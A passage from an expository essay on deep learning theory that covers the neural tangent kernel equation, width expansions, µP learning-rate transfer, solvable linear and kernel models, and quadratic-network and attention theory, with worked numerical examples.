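K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how far a training step on one input changes the output on another. If x runs over the training set itself, one can collect the outputs into a list f, the answers into a list y and the kernel's values into a table K(t), and the equation becomes

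df/dt = −K(t)(f − y).

In the fruit network, ∇f(x) is the contents of the basket. The kernel of the training basket (one apple, one pear) with itself is 1 + 1 = 2, and its kernel with the test basket (three apples, one pear) is 3 + 1 = 4. The price of the test basket therefore rises twice as fast as the price of the training basket. It reaches 4 euros when the training basket reaches 2, which matches the result we got by following the weights.

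The equation holds for any width, any labels and any architecture whose output varies smoothly with its weights. It assumes infinitely small steps, each using the whole training set, and a squared-error loss. Engineers usually take finite steps on small random batches, often with a different update rule. Theorists can correct for finite steps on the whole training set by adding a penalty on curvature.

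### Where the deduction stalls

If K never changed, this would be a linear equation with a textbook solution, and training would amount to regression with a frozen kernel. But K depends on the weights, and the weights move. Differentiating K in the same way gives

dK(xᵢ, xⱼ)/dt = −Σₖ Mᵢⱼₖ (fₖ − yₖ),

where M contains second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. M changes as well, at a rate that involves third derivatives, and so on without end. The tables also grow quickly. With 50,000 training images and a single output, K has 2.5 billion entries and M has 125 trillion.

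The chain does stop in some very simple networks, and one of these shows what theorists hope for in general. Take a single training example with input 1, and n hidden neurons without a nonlinear function. Neuron i multiplies the input by bᵢ, and the output layer multiplies the result by aᵢ, so that f = (1/√n) Σ aᵢbᵢ. All weights start at random with variance 1. The kernel is K = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ² + bᵢ²), which starts close to 2, and working out the derivatives gives

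df/dt = −K(f − y) and dK/dt = −(4/n) f (f − y).

These are two equations in two unknowns. They keep K² − 4f²/n constant, as one can check by differentiating it. Suppose that f starts at 0, K starts at 2, and the right answer is 1. When training ends,

K = √(4 + 4/n) = 2 + 1/n − 1/(4n²) + …

At width 100 the kernel has moved from 2 to 2.01, and at infinite width it doesn't move. In a network with nonlinear layers the equations generally do not close like this, but the pattern of a constant kernel plus corrections in powers of 1/n suggests where to truncate the chain of equations.

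### Expanding in one over the width

Roberts and Yaida make that cut for deep networks. They write the output of the trained network, with final weights θ*, as a Taylor series around the starting weights θ:

f(x; θ*) = f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ) df/dθ + ½(θ* − θ)² d²f/dθ² + …

They list three obstacles to using the series. It has infinitely many terms. The terms are random, because the starting weights are random, and they depend on one another. The trained weights, θ*, depend on the entire course of training.

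In the infinite-width limit that they start from, all three obstacles disappear. Only f and its first derivative matter, the two are statistically independent, and training becomes linear, with an end point that does not depend on the details of the learning algorithm. Over many random starts, the trained outputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Roberts and Yaida nevertheless think this limit a poor model of a deep network. Its hidden representations stay as they were at the start, whereas real networks learn representations, and in experiments the choice of learning algorithm does affect the trained function. They use the limit as the first term of a series for the distribution p of trained functions f*:

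p(f*) = p⁽⁰⁾(f*) + p⁽¹⁾(f*)/n + p⁽²⁾(f*)/n² + …

The expansion has the same form as the virial equation for gases, with width n in place of molar volume. The calculation stops at p⁽¹⁾, the 1/n correction. At this order the second and third derivatives of f matter, while the fourth and higher derivatives contribute only terms of size 1/n² or smaller. The calculation therefore needs only f and its first three derivatives, instead of an infinite series of derivatives. With this correction, the distribution is slightly non-Gaussian, the outcome depends on the learning algorithm, and the hidden representations change during training.

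How wide a network needs to be depends on its depth L, because small random effects build up from layer to layer. This happens even in a linear network of width n with random starting weights of variance 1/n. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. After L layers the product still has mean 1, but its variance is (1 + 2/n)ᴸ − 1, which is roughly 2L/n when L/n is small. At width 100, ten layers give a variance of 0.22, close to the estimate of 0.2, but a hundred layers give 6.2, and the estimate of 2 is far too low.

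Roberts and Yaida find that the ratio of depth to width, L/n, governs their series. When it is close to zero, the infinite-width limit is a decent description, but the network is hardly deep in any relevant sense. When it is small but not negligible, the series cut off at 1/n should be accurate. When it is much larger than 1, networks vary too much between random starts for any such description to exist. The 6.7-billion-weight version of the language model GPT-3 has 32 blocks of width 4,096, a ratio of less than 0.01 counting each block as a layer. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, allow larger ratios.

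On that basis, Roberts and Yaida expect "a great quantitative correspondence" with most networks in practical use. They report having checked their formulas by experiment but did not publish the plots, so readers have to repeat the checks to judge how close the correspondence is. A small L/n may also not be enough. The expansion lets the width grow while the training set stays fixed, but Simon and colleagues point out that in practice widths are far smaller than the number of training examples. Feature learning also enters only as a correction that shrinks as the network widens. A commenter under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a self-described fan of the book, guessed that a limit in which features change even at infinite width is more relevant.

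### Asking only how things scale with width

Greg Yang's Tensor Programs, a series of papers about very wide networks, led to a more modest use of the training equations. Researchers use them to find the power of the network's width, n, with which each quantity in training grows or shrinks, without calculating the trained function. Simon and colleagues compare this with the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent without solving for the flow.

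The small linear network shows what is at stake. Replace the factor 1/√n in its output by 1/n, and multiply the learning rate by n to compensate. The equation for f keeps its form, but the one for K becomes

dK/dt = −4f(f − y),

with no n in it. From the same start, K now rises from 2 to √8, or about 2.83, at every width. The change from 1/√n to 1/n looks like bookkeeping, yet it decides whether a very wide network learns features. Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that something similar holds for deep networks. As Simon and colleagues summarise the result, every scaling in which training neither stalls nor explodes leads to one of two kinds of limit, one with frozen features and one with evolving features. The maximal update parameterisation (µP) is the scaling in which every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up.

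An engineer can use this to set learning rates. Most large language models train with Adam or a close relative, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Every weight then moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. A neuron in a hidden layer receives n inputs z₁, …, zₙ, each of ordinary size, and computes h = Σ wⱼzⱼ.

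At the start the weights are random and independent, with variance 1/n. The sum h has n terms of size about 1/√n, roughly half positive and half negative, so they largely cancel. A sum of n such terms is typically √n times the size of one term, so the size of h is about 1.

In the first training step on this input, the gradient for wⱼ is gzⱼ, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to h. Adam's first step keeps only the sign, so wⱼ changes by −η sign(g) sign(zⱼ), and h changes by

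Δh = −η sign(g) Σ |zⱼ|.

The terms no longer cancel, because each weight has moved in a direction that depends on the sign of its own input. All n terms therefore have the same sign, and their sum is n times the size of one term. To keep Δh the same at every width, η must fall as 1/n.

If the inputs have an average size of 0.5 and the best learning rate found at width 256 is 0.004, one step changes h by about 0.5. At width 4,096, the same rate would change h by about 8, far more than its starting value. The µP rule divides the rate by 16, to 0.00025, which brings the change back to about 0.5. Applying the square-root rule, which is correct for the random starting weights, to the learning rate would give a rate of 0.001 and a change of about 2.

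Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, give the rules for the other layers. For Adam they are as follows, with the usual default in brackets where it differs:

| Weights | Variance at the start | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input layer | independent of n | η |
| Hidden layers | 1/n | η/n (default η) |
| Output layer | 1/n² (default 1/n) | η/n (default η) |

The input layer needs no change because the number of inputs stays fixed as the width grows. The same distinction between sums that cancel and sums that don't explains why the output layer starts with smaller weights. After one step, each hidden value has moved in a direction that depends on the sign of its own output weight, so the n contributions to the change in the output add up, and each has to be of size 1/n. This reasoning also changes the attention mechanism in transformers, the architecture of most language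 models. Attention usually divides the dot product of two vectors with d entries by √d, which is right if the vectors are unrelated. Training makes them related, so µP divides by d.

In a wide transformer with default scaling, a single learning rate for the whole network that is low enough to stop the outputs from blowing up is too low for the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input), so they hardly learn.

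### Does the best learning rate carry over, and why?

If µP is right, one can tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with default scaling, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, while under µP it stayed the same. Their largest test was on the 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3. They tuned a version with 40 million weights and width 256, using 7% of the compute needed to train the large model, and copied the settings to the large model, which has width 4,096. Its validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a model that they retrained with the original settings. They acknowledge that the comparison was not clean, because the retrained model had the wrong type of attention by mistake and used 16-bit arithmetic where the µP model used 32-bit.

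They were also puzzled that the procedure worked. It is useful only if the best learning rate has almost stopped changing by width 256. The loss must still be improving with width, or there would be no point in training the larger model. The theory describes what happens as the width goes to infinity, and does not explain why the learning rate would settle before the loss.

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero value as networks widen, for deep linear networks trained by gradient descent with the first and last layers held fixed. After one step on a single training example, the output of a finite-width network is a polynomial in the learning rate η, with powers up to the number L of trained layers. As the network widens, the coefficients of η², η³ and so on go to zero, and if the squares of the input values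 average 1, the output tends to ηLy, where y is the target. The best rate therefore tends to 1/L, which makes the limiting output equal y. At width n the best rate differs from this limit by an amount of order 1/√n. With default scaling the best rate tends to zero instead, and with the scaling that gives frozen features it grows without bound. For later steps the polynomial is much more complicated, and Hayou has to assume that the limiting loss has a single best learning rate. In his experiments the best rate also carried over between widths in nonlinear networks trained with Adam, which the proof does not cover.

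For tuning on a small network to be useful for a larger one, the best learning rate must settle as width grows, and it must settle quickly enough. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how quickly. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so a learning rate that is off by b raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to b². Copying a setting from a small network beats tuning the larger one directly with the same amount of computation only if b² shrinks faster with width than the loss approaches its limit. They proved that this condition holds for the strength of regularisation in a simple regression model with random features. It appears to fail for a µP network trained to decide whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside a ball, where the estimated b² shrank no faster than the gap between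 the loss and its limit. In another task, the best learning rate looked stable and then jumped at width 8,192, so an engineer tuning below that width would have had no warning.

µP alone does not explain why a learning rate tuned on a narrow language model works so well on wider ones. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that the explanation lies in how the loss falls. At each training step, they split the decrease in loss among directions in each weight matrix and ranked the directions by their contribution. In a small Llama-style transformer trained on Wikipedia text, the top 60 directions accounted for most of the decrease, and their share was almost the same at every width. The benefit of extra width came from the many remaining directions, mostly late in training, and their contribution depended much less on the learning rate. The top directions would then fix the best learning rate early,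 while the rest go on lowering the loss as the network widens. A rate tuned at width 128 was practically optimal at every larger width they tried, up to 2,048. With Muon, an optimiser that spreads each update more evenly over directions, the decrease was less concentrated and the copied rate became noticeably worse than the best one. This fits the conjecture, though Ghosh and colleagues call their evidence qualitative.

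Noci and colleagues offered a related explanation in 2024. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), they found that the sharpness of the loss stays consistent across widths under µP. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, so if the sharpness is constant, the largest stable learning rate is too. Ghosh and colleagues object that it remains unclear how this limit relates to the best learning rate.

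Later work has also narrowed the conditions for transfer. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that copied settings work mainly in the early stages of training, and that engineers have to adjust weight decay to keep them working. The equations may explain why. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), Yaida showed that under µP the leading terms in the equations for a network's outputs do not depend on width, but the smaller terms do, and these can accumulate over a long training run. There is still no general proof of transfer.

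How to scale a network's depth is less settled than how to scale its width. In a residual network with L layers, one can multiply each layer's contribution by 1/L or by 1/√L, and both choices have a well-defined limit as depth grows. Simon and colleagues cite work by Dey and colleagues (2025) in which transformers scaled in these two ways converged to qualitatively different solutions, and they say it is not yet clear which limit matters more. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports disagreement about whether learning rates transfer across depth. It also says that the original normalised transformer did not allow learning rates to transfer, and that later researchers fixed this with new scaling rules.

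### Which steps are assumed

All of these results deserve the name "derivation", but each depends on steps that nobody has deduced for the networks in practical use:

| Derivation | What follows by deduction | What is assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NTK equation | the rate of change of every output, given K(t) | infinitely small steps, the whole training set in each step, squared loss |
| Roberts and Yaida's expansion | the first correction to the infinite-width limit | random starting weights, small L/n, a fixed training set, negligible later terms |
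| µP rule for Adam | the power of n for each layer | very large width, updates that stay aligned with the layer's inputs |
| Hayou's proof | a best learning rate that settles as width grows | no nonlinear functions, first and last layers fixed, one best rate in the limit |

Researchers have challenged the alignment assumption more directly than the others. In the single-neuron calculation, the weights were multiplied by the same inputs they had just been updated on. After thousands of steps on other examples, the weights may match those inputs less well, and the terms would partly cancel. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* mentions a large experimental study from 2024 that questioned the assumption and arrived at different scaling rules, which did no worse than µP in practice. This is a problem for the claim that µP is *the* correct scaling, but less of a problem for the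 practice of tuning small networks, which only requires some scaling under which the best settings stay the same as the network grows.

### Was the theory needed, and does it explain generalisation?

The 1/n rule follows from half a page of algebra, so a sceptic may ask what the theorems added. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) refers to a "maximal-update heuristic", which is to choose the learning rate so that one step changes each neuron's input by an amount of order one. A commenter under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* described µP as just solving for the values that keep activations stable. The essay's author grants that one can rederive µP from a toy model and that such heuristic calculations go back to older rules for setting initial weights, but adds that Tensor Programs made them rigorous.

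I find the history a better defence than the rigour.

Engineers had already used heuristics to arrive at the rule of dividing attention scores by the square root of the head dimension, and at a default scaling whose learning rates do not carry over from narrow models to wide ones. Both assume that weights are unrelated to the signals they multiply, which is true only before training begins. Deriving the scaling from the training equations takes half a page of algebra, which looks obvious once somebody has worked out which sums cancel during training and which add up.

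The objection about generalisation is harder to answer. The same essay's author calls µP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory, but sees nothing in this literature that addresses the puzzles raised by the random-label experiment and by Nagarajan and Kolter. Yang and colleagues looked mainly at training loss. They found that regularisation settings such as weight decay do not carry over well, because the right amount depends on the size of the data set as well as the network. They argue that where regularisation is not what limits performance, as in their experiments, a lower training loss also brings a lower test loss. That is a fair defence of the method, but it assumes that the network generalises.

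The exact neural tangent kernel (NTK) equation is more useful than VC dimension for explaining generalisation because it applies to test inputs as well as training inputs and contains the labels. It gives different test outputs for true and random labels, whereas VC dimension has the same value for both. Predicting test error from the equation requires knowing the kernel between test and training inputs throughout training, and how the correct answers on the test inputs relate to those on the training inputs. For a network of practical size, nobody can yet calculate how the kernel changes during training without approximating it or solving a simpler network instead.

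## The case for solving idealised models

Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator, which physicists solve exactly and use as guides to systems they can't solve. A solvable network is an idealisation in Norton's sense, and theorists hope that some of its properties carry over to real networks.

One argument for solving idealised models is that a solved model can show which ingredient produces an effect. In a real network, depth, nonlinear functions and finite width all act at once. If an effect appears in a model that has depth but no nonlinear functions, the effect does not need nonlinear functions. A solution also gives experimenters a specific quantity to measure. For example, a formula for when a network will have learned half of a given pattern is easier to test than the claim that "networks learn simple things first".

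### A linear network with two layers

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) removed the nonlinear functions from a network with one hidden layer. Its output is then y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Multiplying the two matrices gives a single matrix, so a network without a hidden layer could compute the same function. Any difference the extra layer makes must therefore come from training.

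Their solution rests on three assumptions:

- Training is gradient flow on the squared error.
- The inputs are whitened, which means rescaled so that their components are uncorrelated and vary equally. The only thing about the training data that then affects learning is the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs.
- The starting weights are small and aligned with that matrix.

Singular value decomposition splits a correlation matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs and has a strength s. In data about living things, a strong mode might pair the distinction between plants and animals with features such as roots and legs, and a weaker one might pair the distinction between birds and fish with wings and fins.

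"Aligned" means that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer. Let b be the weight from the input pattern to this direction, and c the weight from there to the output pattern. The network reproduces the mode with strength a = bc, and the mode contributes ½(s − bc)² to the loss. Modes do not share weights, so one can solve for each separately:

τ db/dt = c(s − bc) and τ dc/dt = b(s − bc),

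where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. These equations keep b² − c² constant, much as training kept w₁ − w₂ constant in the fruit network. With small starting weights the constant is close to zero, so Saxe and colleagues set b = c. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (b² + c²)(s − a), and since b² and c² both equal a,

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The mode grows slowly while a is small, then quickly, then slowly again as a approaches s. From a starting value a₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve

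a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)),

which reaches s/2 at time t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

If two modes of strength 4 and 1 both start from a = 0.01, the network has half learned the strong mode at about 0.75τ and the weak one at about 2.3τ. At 1.5τ it has learned 99.8% of the strong mode but only 17% of the weak one.

Without the hidden layer, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a. Starting from zero, the network would have learned half of every mode by time 0.69τ, however strong the mode. The staggered learning therefore comes from the second layer of weights, which makes each layer's weight grow at a rate proportional to the other's.

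Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on artificial data structured like a family tree, with 32 items and 1,000 features. Linear networks with small, random, unaligned starting weights followed the curves closely but learned a little later. So did a network with tanh, an S-shaped nonlinear function, in its hidden layer. They warned that the tanh network's agreement with the formula probably depends on the problem. A linear network can represent only straight-line functions, so it can't learn most real tasks, and at best only its course of learning resembles that of a real network.

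Psychologists had long used nonlinear networks to model how children learn concepts, and the linear model reproduces much of that behaviour too. According to the review chapter *Neural networks* (2023), it accounts qualitatively for how children learn broad distinctions before finer ones, and for some of the false beliefs they hold along the way.

### Stopping before the noise

If training continues for long enough and the hidden layer is wide enough, the linear network reproduces every mode in the training data, so the order in which it learned them doesn't affect the final function. The order does matter when training stops early, and this is how the model relates to generalisation.

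Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, studied generalisation using two linear networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher is fixed and has a few modes, and the student trains on the teacher's outputs plus random noise. Because the theorist knows the teacher, they can calculate the student's test error exactly.

Noise has modes too. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 training examples, and the noise scaled in Lampinen and Ganguli's way, the strengths of the noise modes range from 0 to about 2. Suppose the teacher has a single mode of strength 3. Their formulas then give the following picture:

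- The corresponding mode in the training data has strength 3.33, because noise inflates it. It stands clear of the noise modes, so the student learns it first.
- The noise also tilts the mode's patterns, so their overlap with the teacher's patterns is 8/9 instead of 1.
- If the student starts from very small weights and stops at the best moment, its test error is 1 − (8/9)², or about 0.21. On this scale, always answering zero scores 1.
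- If the student trains to the end, it copies all the noise, and its test error is about 11.

No stopping time would recover a teacher mode of strength 1 or less from the noise. The best test error therefore depends on signal strength and hardly at all on the student's size, provided the student is large enough to fit the data. This supports the conclusion from the random-label experiment that a useful bound must account for the task. However, small starting weights are essential. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) reports that large ones harm generalisation in deep linear networks when data are limited.

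The model also explains why networks take longer to fit random labels. If the teacher's mode has strength 10, the training data contain a mode of strength 10.1. Replacing the outputs with random numbers of the same variance spreads the signal over all 100 modes, the strongest of which has strength 2.8. Starting from a strength of 0.01, the student has learned half of its strongest mode at 0.34τ with the real outputs and at about 1.0τ with the random ones.

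Lampinen and Ganguli then trained networks with one or three hidden layers of leaky ReLUs, nonlinear units that leave positive inputs unchanged and shrink negative ones. Test error again fell in stages, reached a plateau and rose as overfitting set in. The nonlinear networks began to overfit earlier, especially the deeper ones. They suggest this is probably because a noise mode in a nonlinear network can use weights that already serve a strong signal mode, whereas in a linear network it has to grow by itself. The order of events therefore carries over to nonlinear networks, but the best time to stop training does not.

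Early stopping isn't optimal even within the model. When the teacher has several modes of different strengths, gradient descent overfits the strong ones while still learning the weak ones. Lampinen and Ganguli give a procedure that sets the strength of each mode separately, and prove that its test error is never higher than gradient descent's.

One way to correct the linear model is to add back some of the nonlinearity. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds a theory of ReLU networks (a ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero) from linear modules that gates switch on and off.

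### Regression with a frozen kernel

The deep linear network is linear in its inputs but not in its weights. The opposite simplification keeps the network nonlinear in its inputs but makes it linear in its weights. The network's neural tangent kernel K then stays at its starting value, which makes the exact equation for the outputs easy to solve. If the outputs start at zero, training ends at kernel regression, where the prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum of K(x, xⱼ) over the training examples xⱼ.

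A kernel has modes of its own. They are functions φᵢ(x), uncorrelated with one another over the data distribution, and each has an eigenvalue λᵢ that measures how strongly the kernel favours it. One can write any target that the kernel can express as a sum of these functions with coefficients vᵢ. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, describe the outcome of regression through the learnability of each mode,

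Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

which is the fraction of vᵢ that the trained function reproduces on average. The constant κ is the same for every mode. For n training examples, it is the positive solution of

Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n,

where δ, the ridge, is the strength of an optional penalty on complicated functions. Without a ridge, the learnabilities add up to exactly n. Each new example adds one unit of learnability to the total, and the modes compete for it. No kernel can therefore be good at everything, and a kernel generalises well only if it favours the modes that make up the target.

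If the labels contain noise of variance σ², the expected test error is

E = E₀ (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²), with E₀ = n / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²).

The sum is the part of the target that the kernel has not learned. The factor E₀ is always greater than 1 and measures how much the kernel overfits.

Consider a kernel with 10 modes of eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 modes of eigenvalue 0.001, trained on 50 examples without a ridge. The condition on κ is

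10/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.001 + κ) = 50,

which gives κ ≈ 0.024. The strong modes have a learnability of about 0.98 and the weak ones about 0.04. The strong modes take up about 10 of the 50 units between them, and the other 40 are spread thinly over the weak modes. E₀ is 1.29. If the labels have variance 1, so that always answering zero scores 1, the test errors are as follows:

| Labels | Training error | Test error |
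| --- | --- | --- |
| Target made of strong modes | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 90% of the variance in strong modes, 10% in weak ones | 0 | 0.12 |
| Target made of weak modes | 0 | 1.19 |
| Pure noise | 0 | 1.29 |

In all four rows, the same learner, with 1,010 modes for 50 examples, fits its training set perfectly. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern with true and random labels, and here the cause is visible. The kernel learns the part of the target in the strong modes and fits the rest with small contributions from a thousand weak modes. These contributions add up to the right value at the training points but mostly cancel elsewhere, so memorising does little harm. Whether the network generalises depends on how much of the target lies in the strong modes. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) call this task-model alignment in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel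 Regression*. With 500 examples instead of 50, κ falls to 0.001 and the learnability of the weak modes rises to about a half.

Only part of this is a strict deduction. The theorem that learnabilities add up to n is exact for any data set. To derive the formula for test error, however, Simon, Dickens and colleagues had to assume that replacing the kernel's modes with independent Gaussian variables would not change the result. Canatar and colleagues obtained the same formula (with κ multiplied by n) by the replica method, a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. Sollich had published an equivalent estimate in 2001. The formula's predictions agreed well with the test errors that Simon, Dickens and colleagues measured in ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained on artificial tasks and on pairs of image classes. In one of these tasks, the agreement held down to a width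 of 20 neurons.

The kernel model also explains an effect seen in ordinary networks. In 2020 Nakkiran and colleagues noticed that, early in training, a network's test error hardly depends on how many training examples it has. Stopping kernel regression early has nearly the same effect as adding a ridge, with n/δ corresponding to training time. In the example above, when n/δ is 2, which is early in training, the learnability of the strong modes is 0.63 with 50 examples and 0.66 with 500, so the extra data barely help. More data start to help only once training time exceeds 1/κ, with κ calculated for zero ridge. Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared error curves for a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with curves for kernel regression on MNIST. In both cases, the curves for different amounts of data overlapped at first and then separated one by one, starting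 with the smallest data set. Because the two experiments used different data, the curves match in shape but not in value.

The model leaves out feature learning, since the kernel is fixed before training. A network whose internal representations change during training can generalise better than the formula predicts, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Finding the relevant directions

In a single-index model, the correct answer depends on a single weighted sum of the input coordinates, u·x. For example, the inputs might have 1,000 coordinates and the target might be (u·x)² − 1, where u is an unknown direction of length 1. In a multi-index model, the target depends on several such sums, but far fewer than the number of coordinates. The inputs are usually Gaussian, and the student, meaning the model being trained, is a nonlinear network.

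A fixed kernel struggles here because it spreads its learnability over too many functions. For inputs on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, there are 500,499 independent quadratic functions, excluding the constant. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it gives each of these functions the same eigenvalue and the same learnability, L. Total learnability cannot exceed the number of examples, n, so L is at most n/500,499. The test error is at least (1 − L)² of the target's variance, so reducing it to a quarter takes about 250,000 examples. A kernel built around u would need far fewer, but building it would require knowing u in advance.

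Simon, Dickens and colleagues apply the same argument to parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For 21-bit strings, such a kernel needs at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings, to reach the same error.

A nonlinear network can instead find u, which is only 1,000 numbers. Take a student with a single neuron, which computes (w·x)² − 1, where w also has length 1, and give it unlimited Gaussian data. Its test error depends only on the overlap m = w·u. Working out the gradient flow on half the squared error gives

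d(m²)/dt = 8m²(1 − m²).

This has the same form as the equation for a mode of the linear network. A random starting direction in d dimensions has m² ≈ 1/d, so m² reaches ½ at time ⅛ ln(d − 1), which is 0.86 for a thousand dimensions and 1.73 for a million. The calculation is harder with limited examples, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite several proofs that nonlinear networks learn such targets from fewer examples than kernel methods need.

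Some targets give gradient descent a much weaker initial signal. If the target is a third-order polynomial, (u·x)³ − 3u·x, and the student neuron has the same form, the overlap m at first grows at a rate proportional to m² instead of m. In 1,000 dimensions, m starts at around 0.03, so the student stays on its first plateau far longer. The *information exponent* is the lowest power of the overlap that appears in the loss, which is 2 for the quadratic target and 3 for the cubic one. Transforming the labels before training can sometimes lower it, and the *generative exponent* is the lowest value that a transformation can achieve. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to multi-index models, including targets generated by ReLU networks. When this exponent exceeds 2, there is evidence that efficient algorithms need more examples than they would with unlimited computing time.

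It is unclear how much these hard cases matter in practice. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) points out that targets with a large exponent usually depend on finely tuned cancellations, apart from notable cases such as parity, and that a small change to the target removes the difficulty. The theory of Gaussian multi-index models is nonetheless unusually complete. According to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), algorithms now reach the lower limits on the number of examples needed.

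### Quadratic networks and attention

Since 2025, theorists have solved models in which the number of relevant directions grows with the size of the network. Many of these models start from a two-layer network whose hidden neurons square their inputs. If the p neurons have weight vectors w₁, …, w_p, the output depends on them only through the matrix S = Σ wⱼwⱼᵀ, up to scaling. This matrix has at most p nonzero eigenvalues, so the width of the network limits how many directions the network can use.

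In *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026) calculated the test error of the best-fitting quadratic network for Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. The target is also a quadratic function, and the strength of its i-th direction is proportional to i^(−γ). They found that the trained network is what one would get by adding noise to the target matrix, subtracting a constant from every eigenvalue, and keeping the largest positive eigenvalues, up to p of them. Weight decay determines the constant and the network's width determines p, so both make the network drop weak directions.

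When weight decay is light, the error at first falls with width p as p^(−(2γ−1)), because each extra neuron captures another direction of the target. Beyond a width of about (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), where d is the number of inputs and n the number of examples, the error rises in proportion to pd/n, because the extra neurons fit noise. For γ = 1.25, 400 inputs and 40,000 examples, the turning point is at a width of about 6, up to a constant factor. A much wider network can do about as well if its weight decay is tuned, because limiting width and tuning weight decay both give the best possible power law under mild conditions. This makes precise the often vague idea that limiting a network's size and penalising its weights can have the same effect.

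*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) considers the same kind of network with unlimited data and finite training time. It gives a loss that is roughly a power of time plus a power of width. The exponent on width is again −(2γ−1), so two different calculations agree on how the error from limited width scales.

Girardin and colleagues present their formula as an unproved prediction. The limit on width makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so the existing proof for wide networks does not apply. Their evidence is that the formula matches networks trained with 400 inputs, even at a width of 1, and, in the limit of large d, agrees with a separate calculation for gradient flow. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) describes the whole course of training on a finite data set, for networks in which the numbers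 of neurons, inputs and examples all grow together.

Attention has a similar structure. An attention layer compares two token vectors x and x′ through xᵀSx′, where S is the product of the trained query and key matrices. In *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025) introduced a solvable model in which these matrices can be as wide as they are in practical transformers, and calculated the lowest test error that any method could reach. In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) then solved the case of ordinary training with weight decay. They set the query and key matrices equal, so that S = WWᵀ, used Gaussian tokens, and generated the labels with another attention layer of the same form. Test errors from training with Adam at d = 100 agreed with the theory.

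They also found that training W gives better results than training the entries of S directly, even though direct training can reach more functions. A calculation with a single mode shows why this can happen. Suppose a strength of s fits the data best, and the loss is ½(s − S)² plus a penalty. If S = w² and the penalty is w², the minimum is at s − 1, or at zero if s is less than 1. Modes of strength 4 and 1 therefore end up at 3 and 0. If S is trained directly with the penalty ½S², the minimum is at s/2, and they end up at 2 and 0.5. Weight decay on S shrinks both modes in proportion, but weight decay on the factors removes the weak one, which helps when the weak modes are mostly noise.

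In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) found that the choice also affects whether the layer learns at all. They trained on a fresh Gaussian example at every step. When S is trained directly, it can stay in a state that carries no information about the target. With S = WWᵀ, under a mild condition, the layer does better than chance after a number of examples proportional to d² ln d, which is about 7 million for d = 1,000 if the constant is 1. With separate queries and keys, S = UVᵀ, the average attention score settles quickly and everything else changes slowly. The layer then learns on the same scale only if the quick phase breaks the symmetry of the starting point. As in the two-layer linear network, writing one matrix as a product changes what training finds, although it doesn't let the layer compute anything new.

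A solvable model can still be complicated. Xu and colleagues show that a few averages determine the loss of their model, but that predicting how those averages change requires an endless chain of further averages, as with the derivatives of the NTK. In their model, one can safely cut the chain short, because each average involves a product of attention matrices and the error from leaving out the longer products shrinks exponentially with the greatest length kept.

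### What survives in nonlinear networks

The evidence that these results carry over to realistic networks varies a good deal from model to model:

| Model | Removed or assumed | Effect | Test outside the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep linear network | No nonlinear functions, whitened inputs, small starting weights | Strong modes first, noise later, random labels slowly | Stages and late overfitting in tanh and leaky-ReLU networks; nonlinear ones overfit sooner |
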